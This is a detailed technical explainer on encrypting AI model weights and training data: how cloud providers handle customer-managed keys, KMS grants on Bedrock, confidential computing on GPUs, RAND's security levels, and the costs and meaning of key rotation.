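Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, which appears to date from about 2024, covers training data and fine-tuned models. Microsoft's newer Foundry instructions, current in April 2026, list "project artifacts", uploaded files and evaluation data. Fine-tuned weights may count as project artifacts, but a customer who depends on that would need Microsoft to confirm it.

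OpenAI promises to encrypt "customer content", which presumably includes uploaded training files. It keeps these files, and the stored data from fine-tuning jobs, until the customer deletes them. It does not say whether the fine-tuned weights count as customer content.

| Service | Training data | Checkpoints | Final fine-tuned weights | Conversation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock custom models | In the customer's storage, under a key the customer chooses | Not specified | Yes | Outside this feature |
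| AWS, SageMaker reinforcement learning | In the customer's storage, under a key the customer chooses | Yes | Yes (adapter) | Only the model's attempts during training |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (about 2024) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Probably | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, with exceptions |
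| Fireworks (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No |

The table covers customers who choose to use their own key. At all of these companies, customers who do nothing get the provider's default encryption.

### Why the base weights stay under the provider's key

A provider may fine-tune the same base model for thousands of customers, and it keeps that model under its own key. Putting the base weights under customers' keys would be hard to do usefully. If the provider wrapped the base model's data key separately for each customer, revoking one customer's key would achieve nothing, because the provider could still open its own wrapped copy. If it instead encrypted the data key under every customer's key in turn, any customer could shut the model down for everyone by revoking its key.

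A separate encrypted copy for each customer would work, but 1,000 copies of a 2 TB model would take up 2 PB. Revoking a customer's key would also have little effect unless each customer had its own servers, since a server with the base weights in memory can use them for any customer. Separate adapters need much less storage. In the earlier LoRA example, the adapter had 1/256 as many numbers as the matrix it modified. At that ratio, 1,000 adapters for the 2 TB model would take up about 7.8 TB.

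An adapter therefore depends on both the customer and the provider. If the customer withdraws its key, the adapter becomes unreadable, but the base model still serves everyone else. The provider can also make the adapter useless by withdrawing the base model, and the customer's key can't prevent this. The customer can't use its key to get a copy of the base weights either, because that key never protected them.

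How serious this is depends on whether the customer has the adapter and can get the base model elsewhere. Bedrock keeps custom models in storage that AWS controls. The SageMaker jobs write the adapter to the customer's own storage, so the customer has the file. If the base model is free to download, the customer can run the two together on other machines. If only the provider has the base model, the customer may be able to read the adapter file but not use it.

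Complete models that customers bring themselves are an exception. Bedrock lets customers import models they have made from open ones such as Llama, and AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes an optional customer-managed key that adds a second layer of encryption over AWS's own. This key covers the base weights because the customer supplied that copy of them. Revoking it locks Bedrock out of that copy without affecting anyone else's. AWS's KMS operates both layers, though, so a customer who wants a key held outside AWS still needs an external key store.

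### Bedrock's permissions, step by step

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on Bedrock to summarise patient records. One team trains the model and a separate application uses it. Each acts through an AWS role, an identity to which administrators attach permissions. Bedrock gets its own access through grants, which are permissions to use a key, separate from the key's main rules.

1. The hospital creates a symmetric key and attaches a key policy, the document that determines who may use the key and how. One statement lets the training team's role generate data keys, decrypt, look up the key's details and create grants. Another lets the application's role decrypt and nothing else. AWS recommends adding a condition that both roles can use the key only through Bedrock.
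2. Someone on the training team starts a job and names the key. Bedrock uses that person's permission to create a primary grant, which allows Bedrock itself to perform the same four operations.
3. Bedrock uses the primary grant to check the key and to create a secondary grant for the job. The secondary grant allows Bedrock to look up the key, generate data keys and decrypt, but not to create further grants.
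4. The job encrypts the finished model and stores it. Bedrock then retires the secondary grant but keeps the primary one.
5. If the hospital reserves computing capacity for the model, Bedrock creates another secondary grant for that task and retires it afterwards.
6. When the application calls the model, Bedrock checks that the application's role is able to decrypt a small piece of ciphertext stored beside the model.
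7. When the hospital deletes the model, Bedrock retires the primary grant.

The primary grant has to outlast the first job because Bedrock needs the key again later, when the person who started the job may have logged off or left the hospital. The secondary grants limit the damage if one job goes wrong. An intruder who took over a copying job could decrypt while it ran but could not create new grants to use later.

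Because the primary grant is long-lived, AWS also keeps permission to decrypt the model when nobody is using it. Removing an employee's role from the key policy does not cancel a grant that the employee's job created. To end that access, the hospital has to revoke the grant or block Bedrock in the key policy.

The check in step 6 lets the hospital use its key policy to decide who may run the model. If the hospital restricts the key to use through Bedrock, as AWS advises, the application never receives a data key, so a programmer who takes over the application can query the model but cannot use the application's role to unwrap the weights. However, AWS's sample policy has the same placeholder role in both statements, and an administrator who fills in one name for both gives the application all the training team's permissions.

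Copying a model can also put the copy outside the original owner's control. The role that makes the copy needs permission to decrypt under the source model's key, but can encrypt the copy under a different key. If a partner of the hospital encrypts a copy under the partner's own key, revoking the hospital's key later does not affect that copy. An owner who shares a model should therefore treat permission to decrypt and copy it as permission to keep it.

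SageMaker's reinforcement learning jobs need less ongoing access to the key than Bedrock does. Each job gets a write grant for its own checkpoints. A job that continues from an earlier one also gets a read grant, which allows it only to decrypt the earlier checkpoint. Both grants expire when the job ends, since SageMaker no longer needs the key by then, whereas Bedrock keeps the model in order to run it.

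### How much control the customer has

The customer's software encrypts the dataset before uploading it, and Fireworks decrypts it to train the model. Fireworks tells customers that they "stay in control" because it cannot read their stored data without a response from their key management service (KMS). This is true until the data is decrypted, but Fireworks acknowledges that training processes it in plaintext. Its claim that plaintext never leaves the customer's environment therefore applies only to the upload.

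A KMS checks the requester's identity but not the reason for the request. A request to decrypt a chat so that its user can continue it looks much like one to decrypt it so that an employee can read it. Once the provider has the data key, it can save the plaintext, and no later action on the wrapping key will erase that copy. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* confirms that OpenAI keeps data keys in memory to avoid calling the customer's KMS each time. Anthropic's late-November documentation has a section on what Anthropic "can preserve outside your key".

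It also matters who enforces a customer's refusal to allow decryption. Amazon runs both Bedrock and the KMS that is supposed to block decryption. With OpenAI, Anthropic or Fireworks, the customer can keep the key with a different company, and the AI provider would have to get past that company's controls. This is an advantage, but it doesn't protect data that the provider has already decrypted.

Audit logs show that someone unwrapped a data key but not what they did with it, which weakens any argument by providers that the logs would expose misuse. Every call to the customer's key appears in the customer's own cloud account, where the provider cannot quietly edit the record. Fireworks notes that the record includes calls that fail after revocation. OpenAI's caching makes the record less detailed, and OpenAI warns customers not to expect the number of KMS calls to match the number of messages.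 One call may open an hour's or a day's worth of data, since OpenAI's FAQ gives the interval for changing data keys as about 60 minutes in one place and as 24 hours for new data in another.

The SageMaker jobs call the KMS for every read and write, so they leave a much more detailed log. OpenAI's reason for caching is that constant calls would make the service slower and more expensive, and would make it fail whenever the KMS did. Frequent calls are probably practical for a training job that reads large files, but they would be harder to justify for a chat service handling millions of short messages.

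Narrow permissions limit what a provider can do to the key itself. The policy in Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* allows Anthropic's role to encrypt, decrypt and look up the key's details, but not to delete the key or change its rules. Every encryption or decryption request must also carry the customer's organisation ID. This guards against a "confused deputy" attack, in which one customer tricks a provider with access to many customers' keys into using another customer's key. Anthropic also tells customers to copy its role's name only from its website, because someone who emailed a false name could get a customer to authorise the wrong party.

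These limits work well against outsiders and other customers. They do much less against the provider, because the provider keeps the permission to decrypt.

Contracts can limit the purposes for which a provider uses decrypted data, which a KMS cannot detect. Microsoft promises that customers' training data is not available to OpenAI or other customers, and that fine-tuned models are for the customer's exclusive use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* classify the material that customers supply for fine-tuning as the customer's content. AWS promises to use fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning and not to keep it after the job is complete. These promises probably matter more than the key in everyday use, because they apply while the provider is handling plaintext. But a customer can enforce them only after discovering a breach, which may not appear in the log.

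Customers can gain more control by keeping the stored data as well as the key. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that scans records for misuse and can leave them in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. Automated systems flag suspicious patterns, and the customer's staff review them. Anthropic's software still has to read the records, but the customer can delete the files directly instead of only withholding a key. OpenAI has previewed a comparable system and is also developing a version that stores the data at OpenAI under customer-controlled keys.

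For some data, a provider can give up the ability to decrypt. OpenAI lets customers register a separate RSA key for recovering data from its safety-monitoring system. OpenAI needs only the public half of the key, so it cannot decrypt the data. This works for records that a provider writes and never has to read again, but not for a fine-tuned model, which the provider must decrypt every time it loads the model onto a server.

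A customer-managed key lets a customer stop future decryption and see a partial record of past decryption. This is useful, particularly if the relationship with the provider ends badly, but it doesn't let the customer control what the provider does with the data while the provider can still decrypt it.

### Separating duties inside a provider

When a customer keeps its key in its own account, different organisations hold the key and the encrypted files, and a thief has to get something from each. A provider holds both for its own base weights, so it has to create this separation among its own staff and systems.

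The basic rule is that nobody who manages the key should also be able to use it, and that people who work on models should reach the weights only through controlled systems. A workable division might look like this:

| Role | Change the key's rules | Use the key | Read the encrypted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key administrator | Yes, with a second person's approval | No | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | Yes |
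| Model engineer | No | Only through approved jobs | Only through approved jobs |
| Training cluster | No | To save checkpoints and resume from them | Its own run only |
| Server running a model | No | To decrypt that model | That model only |

When different people administer storage and keys, a storage administrator who copies the files gets only ciphertext, and a key administrator has no files to decrypt. A third group should hold the audit logs so that neither administrator can erase the evidence of an attempt to obtain the weights.

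The weak point is that an administrator who can edit a key policy can usually give themselves or someone else permission to decrypt. Separating key administration from decryption therefore offers little protection unless a second person must approve each policy change. The approver should come from another team and see exactly what will change, because a colleague who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

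Requiring approval from two particular people can cause delays. If each is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. If any three of five people can approve, enough of them are reachable 99.1% of the time. This can also be safer. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling each approver, independently of the others, the chance of controlling both people in the pair is 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for at least three of the five. The real advantage is smaller because the risks are not independent in practice. For example, one convincing email could fool several colleagues.

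A provider can enforce such a rule in software or split a secret into shares that people must combine. Software is more convenient, but whoever can change it can remove the rule. Shares avoid this problem and suit rare operations, such as restoring a backup of a key, but they don't suit a server that has to be able to load a model at any hour.

Servers have to load the model routinely without human approval, so an engineer who can change the code on a server can make it save the decrypted model somewhere else, using permission the server already has. The two-person rule therefore has to cover changes to the code on these servers as well as changes to the key.

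Customers need a similar division on a smaller scale. In Microsoft's Foundry, giving the service access to a key requires one administrative role on the key vault, and choosing the key requires another on the Foundry resource, so a company can assign the roles to different people. SageMaker lets administrators restrict training jobs to approved keys, so an engineer can't encrypt the company's adapter under a key the company doesn't control. Anthropic's sample policy gives the customer's AWS account every permission over the key, including administration and decryption, and leaves the customer to divide these permissions among its staff.

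A security engineer who sees weights leaving the network at night should be able to suspend access without a second person's approval, because suspension is reversible. Destroying a key is permanent, so it should require at least as many approvals as granting access to it.

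## Decrypting weights to run a model

A server has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, because every calculation uses their actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, was not yet fast enough to avoid this, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The weights therefore stay in plaintext for as long as the model is running, which can be months for a popular model.

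### From storage to the accelerator

On an ordinary server, loading a model goes like this:

1. The server proves its identity to the storage service and the KMS, normally with a temporary credential from the cloud platform.
2. It downloads the encrypted file and has the KMS unwrap the data key.
3. It decrypts the file in main memory.
4. It copies the plaintext weights to one or more accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs).
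5. It erases the data key and the copy in main memory. The copy in the accelerators stays until the server unloads the model.

| Place | Data key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Wrapped | Encrypted |
| KMS | Plaintext, briefly | None |
| Server's main memory | Plaintext while loading | Plaintext while loading, sometimes longer |
| Link from main processor to accelerators | None | Plaintext while loading |
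| Accelerator memory | None | Plaintext while the model runs |

Encryption at rest can't stop an intruder who takes over the server while the model is running, or a cloud administrator who copies the machine's memory, because neither needs a key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also lists people with physical access to the machine as a threat, since they could tap its internal connections. The language model developer Cohere warns customers in its *Security Model* documentation that an infrastructure provider can normally read anything in a server's memory.

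Nor can it stop an attacker who steals the server's credential, because the KMS can't tell which program is using it.

Plaintext can also end up on disk. An operating system may move some of the contents of memory to disk when memory runs short, and it may save a copy of memory after a crash for engineers to examine. Either file could contain weights or a data key. Li, Ma and Yan disabled both features in the system they built for running private adapters, described in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026).

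If the developer trained the model on ordinary servers, a plaintext copy of the weights may exist before the first encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted version is ready.

### Releasing a key only to approved code

Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the cloud company's own software. A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. The hardware also provides attestation, which is signed evidence of the code the TEE is running. A key broker is a KMS that requires this evidence, so it can check the program as well as the account before releasing the key.

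The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works roughly as follows:

1. The developer builds the program that will load the model and gives the broker its measurements. These are hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code.
2. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures the software that it loads.
3. The TEE creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the public key.
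4. The TEE sends the broker this document and the wrapped data key.
5. The broker checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurements match the approved ones.
6. The broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
7. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

The rest of the machine passes these messages along but can't read the data key. The public key has to be in the signed document, because otherwise an intruder could forward a real TEE's attestation and receive the data key themselves. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that ensures only the virtual machine that requested a disk key can use it.

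Li and colleagues' system shows the checks in more detail. A company owns a private adapter and wants to run it with a public base model on a cloud server that it doesn't trust. It sends the server a random 32-byte challenge, *n*, to make sure that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The TEE calculates

*d* = SHA-512(*p*, *n*, *K*, *s*, *ρ*, *w*, *H*)

where *K* is the public key of the server's encrypted connection and *H* is a hash of the log of everything that ran during start-up. The other values identify the protocol version, session, role and workload. The processor signs *d* together with its measurements. The company releases the adapter's 256-bit key only if the signature is valid, the processor has its latest security updates, the software is on the approved list and *d* matches.

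The TEE then decrypts the adapter with AES-256-GCM and passes it to the program that runs the model, without writing it to disk. With a base model of 0.6 billion weights, the TEE was ready an average of 9 seconds after receiving the key, and with one of 8 billion, it took 29 seconds.

During the tests, an automatic update changed three entries in the server's boot menu, and the company's software withheld the key. This was the correct response, since a hash doesn't show whether a change is harmless or malicious. An operator therefore has to get new measurements approved before each update, or its servers won't be able to load the model when they restart.

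### Trusting the program and the broker

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports weights, the TEE will run that function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small program whose source code everyone involved can inspect. Each party should also be able to build it independently and get exactly the same file, so that nobody can add code during the build without being detected.

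Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a system for decrypting the weights of its own models. A small loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Most of the server's software stays outside the loader and can change often. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.

The broker is another possible weak point. If it is an ordinary cloud KMS, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can remove the attestation requirement from the key policy. Running a separate broker on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. The broker could also run inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load a particularly risky model. That might suit a model with a few long-running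 servers, but not a service that adds servers whenever demand rises.

### Support on GPUs and what it costs

A TEE on the main processor isn't enough for a large model, because the weights also pass through GPU memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can join the protected area. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into each GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's evidence together with the main processor's. The main processor decrypts the weights inside its own TEE and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU.

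NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Blackwell chips, including groups of up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted links between them. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin generation is the third to offer it. Cohere sells a service that runs models this way. In a post published with the 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and that until they do, it will rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for isolating virtual machines.

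Asad and Grunseid measured the cost on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with and without confidential computing.

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, tuned software | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
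| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With encryption on, the GPU calculates almost as fast, but communication is slower. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it has to cross an encrypted channel. A program that sends 185 commands for each step of text generation therefore takes over 2 milliseconds longer per step. Bundling the commands together makes this delay much smaller. Standard software can also leave the GPU idle while it waits for encrypted results to return. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also slows those links by 10 to 18%, which matters most in training.

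Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing seems to add little overhead, but they report bad results as well as good ones. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

Confidential computing slows loading a model far more than running it. In one test, data moved to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second with confidential computing and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, the 140 GB model from the earlier example would take 40 seconds to copy instead of 3. Another test by the same researchers reached about 10 GB per second with confidential computing, which would shorten the copy to 14 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but it is more of a problem for a service that keeps swapping models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100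 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that found slower swapping on confidential GPUs.

Running a model without a GPU is much slower. In Li and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-weight model produced 2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second in a TEE on the main processor, compared with 72 on an attested NVIDIA H20 GPU.

### Weaknesses in the hardware protection

Most TEEs aim to keep out hostile software. For example, they protect a virtual machine from the software that manages it, but users still depend on the chip maker and the cloud operator, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). An attacker who can open the server and attach equipment to it is harder to defend against.

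*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's system, identifies three targets for attack: the confidential virtual machine, its connection to the GPU, and the GPU itself. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so a flaw in its software could expose the weights even if the GPU works correctly. For GPUs, the study lists published work on code injection, poor isolation between users who share a chip, and side channels. A side channel is an indirect clue to what a chip is processing, such as its electromagnetic emissions or the timing of its memory use. Li and colleagues cite attacks on Intel's TEEs that count instructions or run a program one step at a time. Attestation doesn't help against these attacks, because the approved program is running as it should.

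### What RAND's security levels ask of keys

Much of the current discussion stems from a framework by RAND, a US research institute. RAND (2024) used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for model weights, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks of keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption |
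| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and keys |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored hackers | Keys generated inside the TEE and stored only there |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | No way to recover a lost key |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice. Level 3 rules out sharing a physical machine with other organisations, which is common among cloud customers. Level 4 also requires the TEE to withstand physical attack and to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs had no protection against physical attack and might not be ready for production use. GPU TEEs are now in commercial use, but the weaknesses above suggest that resistance to physical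 attack is still the hardest part of level 4.

At level 4, the key must exist only inside the TEE. Li and colleagues' system doesn't meet this requirement, because the adapter's owner holds the key and sends it to the TEE. Neither does any design in which an outside broker releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that level 4 effectively requires the broker to run inside the TEE. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of a machine that must never be switched off. If that machine failed and no other TEE had the key, the encrypted weights would be lost. A developer that keeps a backup key elsewhere to prevent this is arguably no longer at level 4.

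At level 5, RAND calls for keeping the weights, not just the keys, inside an HSM-like device that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device. RAND also asked for a casing that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, although that standard has only four levels.

Later work supports the general direction but is less specific about keys. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI accelerators, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production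 systems. For example, companies struggle to manage keys at scale and to investigate incidents when they can't look inside the TEE.

Anthropic called its design a sketch and said it was too early to predict what would come of it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a more general guide, recommends encrypting deployed weights in storage and in transit and using hardware-based encryption, but its list of controls for weights doesn't cover where keys should be generated or kept. A developer can therefore follow much of the current advice without meeting RAND's rule for keys at level 4.

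### Stealing 2 TB or 32 bytes

RAND also relies on the large size of the weights to make them harder to steal. At level 3, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave the server, to 400 KB an hour in RAND's example. At that rate, stealing 2 TB of weights would take about 570 years. Level 4 limits all traffic leaving the protected area to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, using hardware such as low-bandwidth cables.

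A thief doesn't need all 2 TB, though. Models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which would reduce the 2 TB to 500 GB. Part of a model may also be enough to be dangerous. At 100 GB a year (5% of the 2 TB), stealing the 4-bit copy would take five years, and stealing a quarter of it would take 15 months. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

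Some of RAND's suggested limits are too loose. RAND suggests keeping total output at level 3 below 1% of the weights' size per year, but also suggests that up to 50 researchers could each have a quota of 1 GB a month. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, or 30% of a 2 TB model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out a 4-bit copy of that model in ten months. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

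None of these limits would stop a key from leaking. A 32-byte key would pass through the 400 KB-an-hour connection in about 0.3 seconds, and someone could also write it on a piece of paper. Using more keys makes little difference. If each of a model's 700 weight tensors had its own data key, the keys would total 22 KB and take just over three minutes to send. Side channels are also more worrying for keys than for weights, because a leak far too slow to extract the weights may be fast enough to extract a key.

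A stolen key is useless without the encrypted file, so the damage it does depends on where copies of that file are stored. If every copy is behind the same output limit, a thief with the key still has to wait years to get the weights out. If a copy is in ordinary cloud storage, the thief may already have it and need only the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that encrypted weights can be stored somewhere less secure than the TEE. This is convenient, and it is safe as long as the key doesn't leak, but the weights' size no longer slows a thief down. A developer that wants both encryption and size to protect the weights has to limit access to encrypted copies almost as strictly as to plaintext ones.

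### Weights on customers' own machines

When a developer ships encrypted weights to a customer, the customer already has the encrypted file, so only the key and the hardware protect the weights from theft.

For servers, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can supply the encrypted model and a virtual machine to run it. The customer starts the virtual machine on approved hardware. A key-release service checks the attestation and then sends the key to the virtual machine. The customer can shut the model down but shouldn't be able to read the weights. Everything that handles or contains plaintext has to be inside the protected area, including the program that runs the model and the intermediate results of its calculations.

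NVIDIA says that the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. That depends on the TEE being secure against the customer, who has the server on its own premises and plenty of time to take it apart. A developer worried about theft by a government should be reluctant to ship its best model this way.

Weights are harder still to protect on phones and other small devices. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model, and protects it with a key derived from a secret that only the secure part of the chip can read. But that part may be too slow to run the model. In *Amulet* (2025), the TEE obtains the key through attestation, decrypts the weights and disguises them mathematically, so that an unprotected GPU can do most of the computation without access to the originals.

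*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) avoids decrypting the whole model on the device by shipping weights that anyone can read but that don't work properly. It uses singular value decomposition to break each weight matrix *W* into simple patterns ordered by strength, then removes the strongest ones, normally four, which together form a matrix *L*. The device gets *W* − *L*.

To make the model work again, they add *L* to the customer's adapter, *BA*. Since this would reveal *L* to anyone who copied the adapter, they split the result into a secret part *S*, which stays in a TEE, and a remainder *R*, which they scramble and store normally. An authorised device combines the parts:

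(*W* − *L*) + *R* + *S* = *W* + *BA*

The base model is therefore useless on its own, while the fine-tuned model works exactly as before. When Ahn and colleagues tried this on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a score for how well its pictures matched their descriptions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. The language model GPT-2 kept repeating the same word. For authorised users, the method slowed the image generator by 0.2% on a phone, but the researchers could time only one part of the model because the phone had too little memory for the rest.

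*LoREnc* (short for "low-rank encryption") doesn't offer the security of AES. Ahn and colleagues claim that the method resists attempts to repair the model in practice, but not that repair is impossible. They assume the secret part is safe in the TEE, and exclude physical side channels and direct leaks of the secret.

Even within those limits, the protection is partial. *LoREnc* reports that retraining the damaged image generator on 100,000 examples raised its score to 0.231. The paper describes this as far below the original, but it recovers about three-quarters of what the model had lost, after only one pass through the data. A determined thief with more data might well do better. Partial encryption with CryptoTensors could have the same weakness. The *LoREnc* method could discourage casual copying of a model on a phone, but it wouldn't be enough for weights that are dangerous in the wrong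 hands.

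## Rotating keys

Weights and checkpoints may stay in storage for years. In that time, employees with access to the keys leave, auditors ask when the keys last changed, and someone may steal a key. The owner can respond with three operations that people often lump together as "key rotation". They differ enormously in how much work they take, and only two help protect existing files.

### Changing the wrapping key, the data key or both

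Let *P* be a checkpoint, *D*₁ its data key and *K*₁ the wrapping key. Leaving out nonces, tags and metadata, the owner stores

*C*₁ = Encrypt(*D*₁, *P*)

*W*₁ = Wrap(*K*₁, *D*₁)

Rotation in the strict sense adds a new version of the wrapping key, *K*₂. The KMS wraps new data keys under *K*₂ and keeps *K*₁ to unwrap the old ones. Neither *C*₁ nor *W*₁ changes.

To re-wrap the data key, the KMS unwraps *D*₁ with *K*₁ and wraps it again under *K*₂:

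*W*₂ = Wrap(*K*₂, *D*₁)

The owner replaces *W*₁ with *W*₂ and leaves the encrypted checkpoint alone, since *D*₁ still opens it.

To re-encrypt the checkpoint, a program decrypts it and encrypts it again under a new data key, *D*₂:

*C*₂ = Encrypt(*D*₂, *P*)

*W*₃ = Wrap(*K*₂, *D*₂)

| Operation | What changes in storage | What the old keys can still open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a version | Nothing | *K*₁ opens every existing data key |
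| Re-wrapping | The wrapped data key | *K*₁ opens only leftover copies of *W*₁, but *D*₁ still opens the checkpoint |
| Re-encryption | The file and its wrapped data key | *D*₁ opens only leftover copies of *C*₁ |

Leftover copies are easy to miss. They may be in a backup, in a duplicate in another region, or among the earlier versions that a storage service saves automatically. Someone with *K*₁ and an old backup can read the checkpoint, no matter what the owner has since done to the main copy.

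Providers sometimes use "re-encrypt" for both of the last two operations. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, for example, uses the word for a command that changes only the wrapped data key.

### The cost for 100 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints of 14 TB, each with its own data key. Adding a version of the wrapping key creates one 32-byte key and requires no work on the files. Re-wrapping the 100 data keys processes 3.2 KB in total. Even at a tenth of a second per key, it would take ten seconds.

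Re-encryption means reading and rewriting 1.4 PB, which takes about 39 hours at 10 GB per second and 16 days at 1 GB per second. Storage and networks limit the speed, because two parallel streams could decrypt more than 10 GB per second at the speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for CryptoTensors. The developer also needs space for each new copy before deleting the old one, which means at least 14 TB if it processes one checkpoint at a time.

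Re-encryption also carries a security risk because it puts every checkpoint in plaintext in some server's memory, whereas re-wrapping can happen entirely inside the KMS. A developer who re-encrypts after a break-in, on machines the intruder still controls, could expose weights that the intruder had not yet been able to read.

Using more data keys makes re-wrapping slower but hardly affects re-encryption. If the KMS had wrapped a separate key for each of the 1,024 shards in every checkpoint, the developer would have 102,400 keys to re-wrap, which would take just under three hours at the same speed, one key at a time.

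In January 2026, AWS announced in *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* that its storage service, S3, now offers re-wrapping as a single command. In some of its older advice, AWS still tells customers to read and rewrite each file. The command typically finishes in milliseconds, whatever the file's size, and works on files in cold storage without restoring them first. A batch job can apply it to billions of files. It works only on files that S3 encrypted, so a developer whose own program encrypts files before uploading them has to re-wrap those files' data keys separately.

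The command also doesn't update every copy of a file. If a storage bucket keeps earlier versions, the command changes only the current one unless the caller names another. It doesn't update duplicates in other buckets. It also fails on files under Object Lock, a feature that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting them. Administrators can lift some of these locks early, but not the strictest kind. Using the strictest lock on archived weights is a sensible precaution against sabotage, but the developer then can't use the command to move them to a new wrapping key until the lock expires.

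### NIST's limits for stored data

NIST calls the time during which a key may be used its cryptoperiod. Barker and Barker's draft suggests a fixed number of years for most types of key, but for keys that protect stored data, it limits how much a key may encrypt and lets the owner keep decrypting for as long as necessary.

| Key | Limit on encrypting or wrapping | Limit on decrypting or unwrapping |
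|---|---|---|
| Data key for stored files | An amount of data, such as one file | As long as the data must stay available or confidential |
| Wrapping key for stored keys | A number of keys | As long as anyone needs the wrapped keys |
| Data key for network traffic | Up to two years | Up to three years more |
| Wrapping key for sending keys over a network | Up to two years | Up to three years more |

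The draft recommends encrypting with the two network keys for only a day or a week if they handle very large volumes of data. It suggests using a private signature key for one to three years, and keys that prove someone's authority to use a system for no more than two years.

These periods are rough. Barker and Barker explain that the choice between one year and two depends mainly on how likely someone is to get unauthorised access to the key in that time. How long AES can resist attack matters little to this choice. If an eavesdropper has stolen the key to a company's network traffic, replacing it limits the damage by stopping them from reading next month's messages. Replacing the key to a finished weight file doesn't limit the damage in this way, because everything worth stealing is already encrypted under the old key.

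In the draft, Barker and Barker also call the cost of changing keys "painfully high" in some cases, such as re-encrypting a very large database, and accept that it may be better to spend the money on protecting a key for longer. They warn that frequent changes can backfire when people make mistakes, particularly if losing access to the data would be a disaster. That warning applies to a developer with only one copy of its weights.

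The draft says a leaked wrapping key should not expose "vast numbers" of data keys, but it gives no exact limit. One wrapping key per model seems a reasonable reading, because a leak would expose only that model's checkpoints, 100 in the example above. A single wrapping key for the whole company would be hard to reconcile with the draft.

Earlier revisions discussed wrapping keys for storage and for transmission together, but the draft separates them. Until NIST finalises it, an auditor may still expect a fixed period.

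### What yearly rotation does for finished weights

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027, encrypts the weights, and keeps them for ten years. If the KMS rotates the wrapping key every January, it will have created ten more versions by 2037, but the weights' data key will still be wrapped under the original. If the wrapping key belongs to that model alone and nobody saves any more files for it, the ten new versions will never have encrypted anything.

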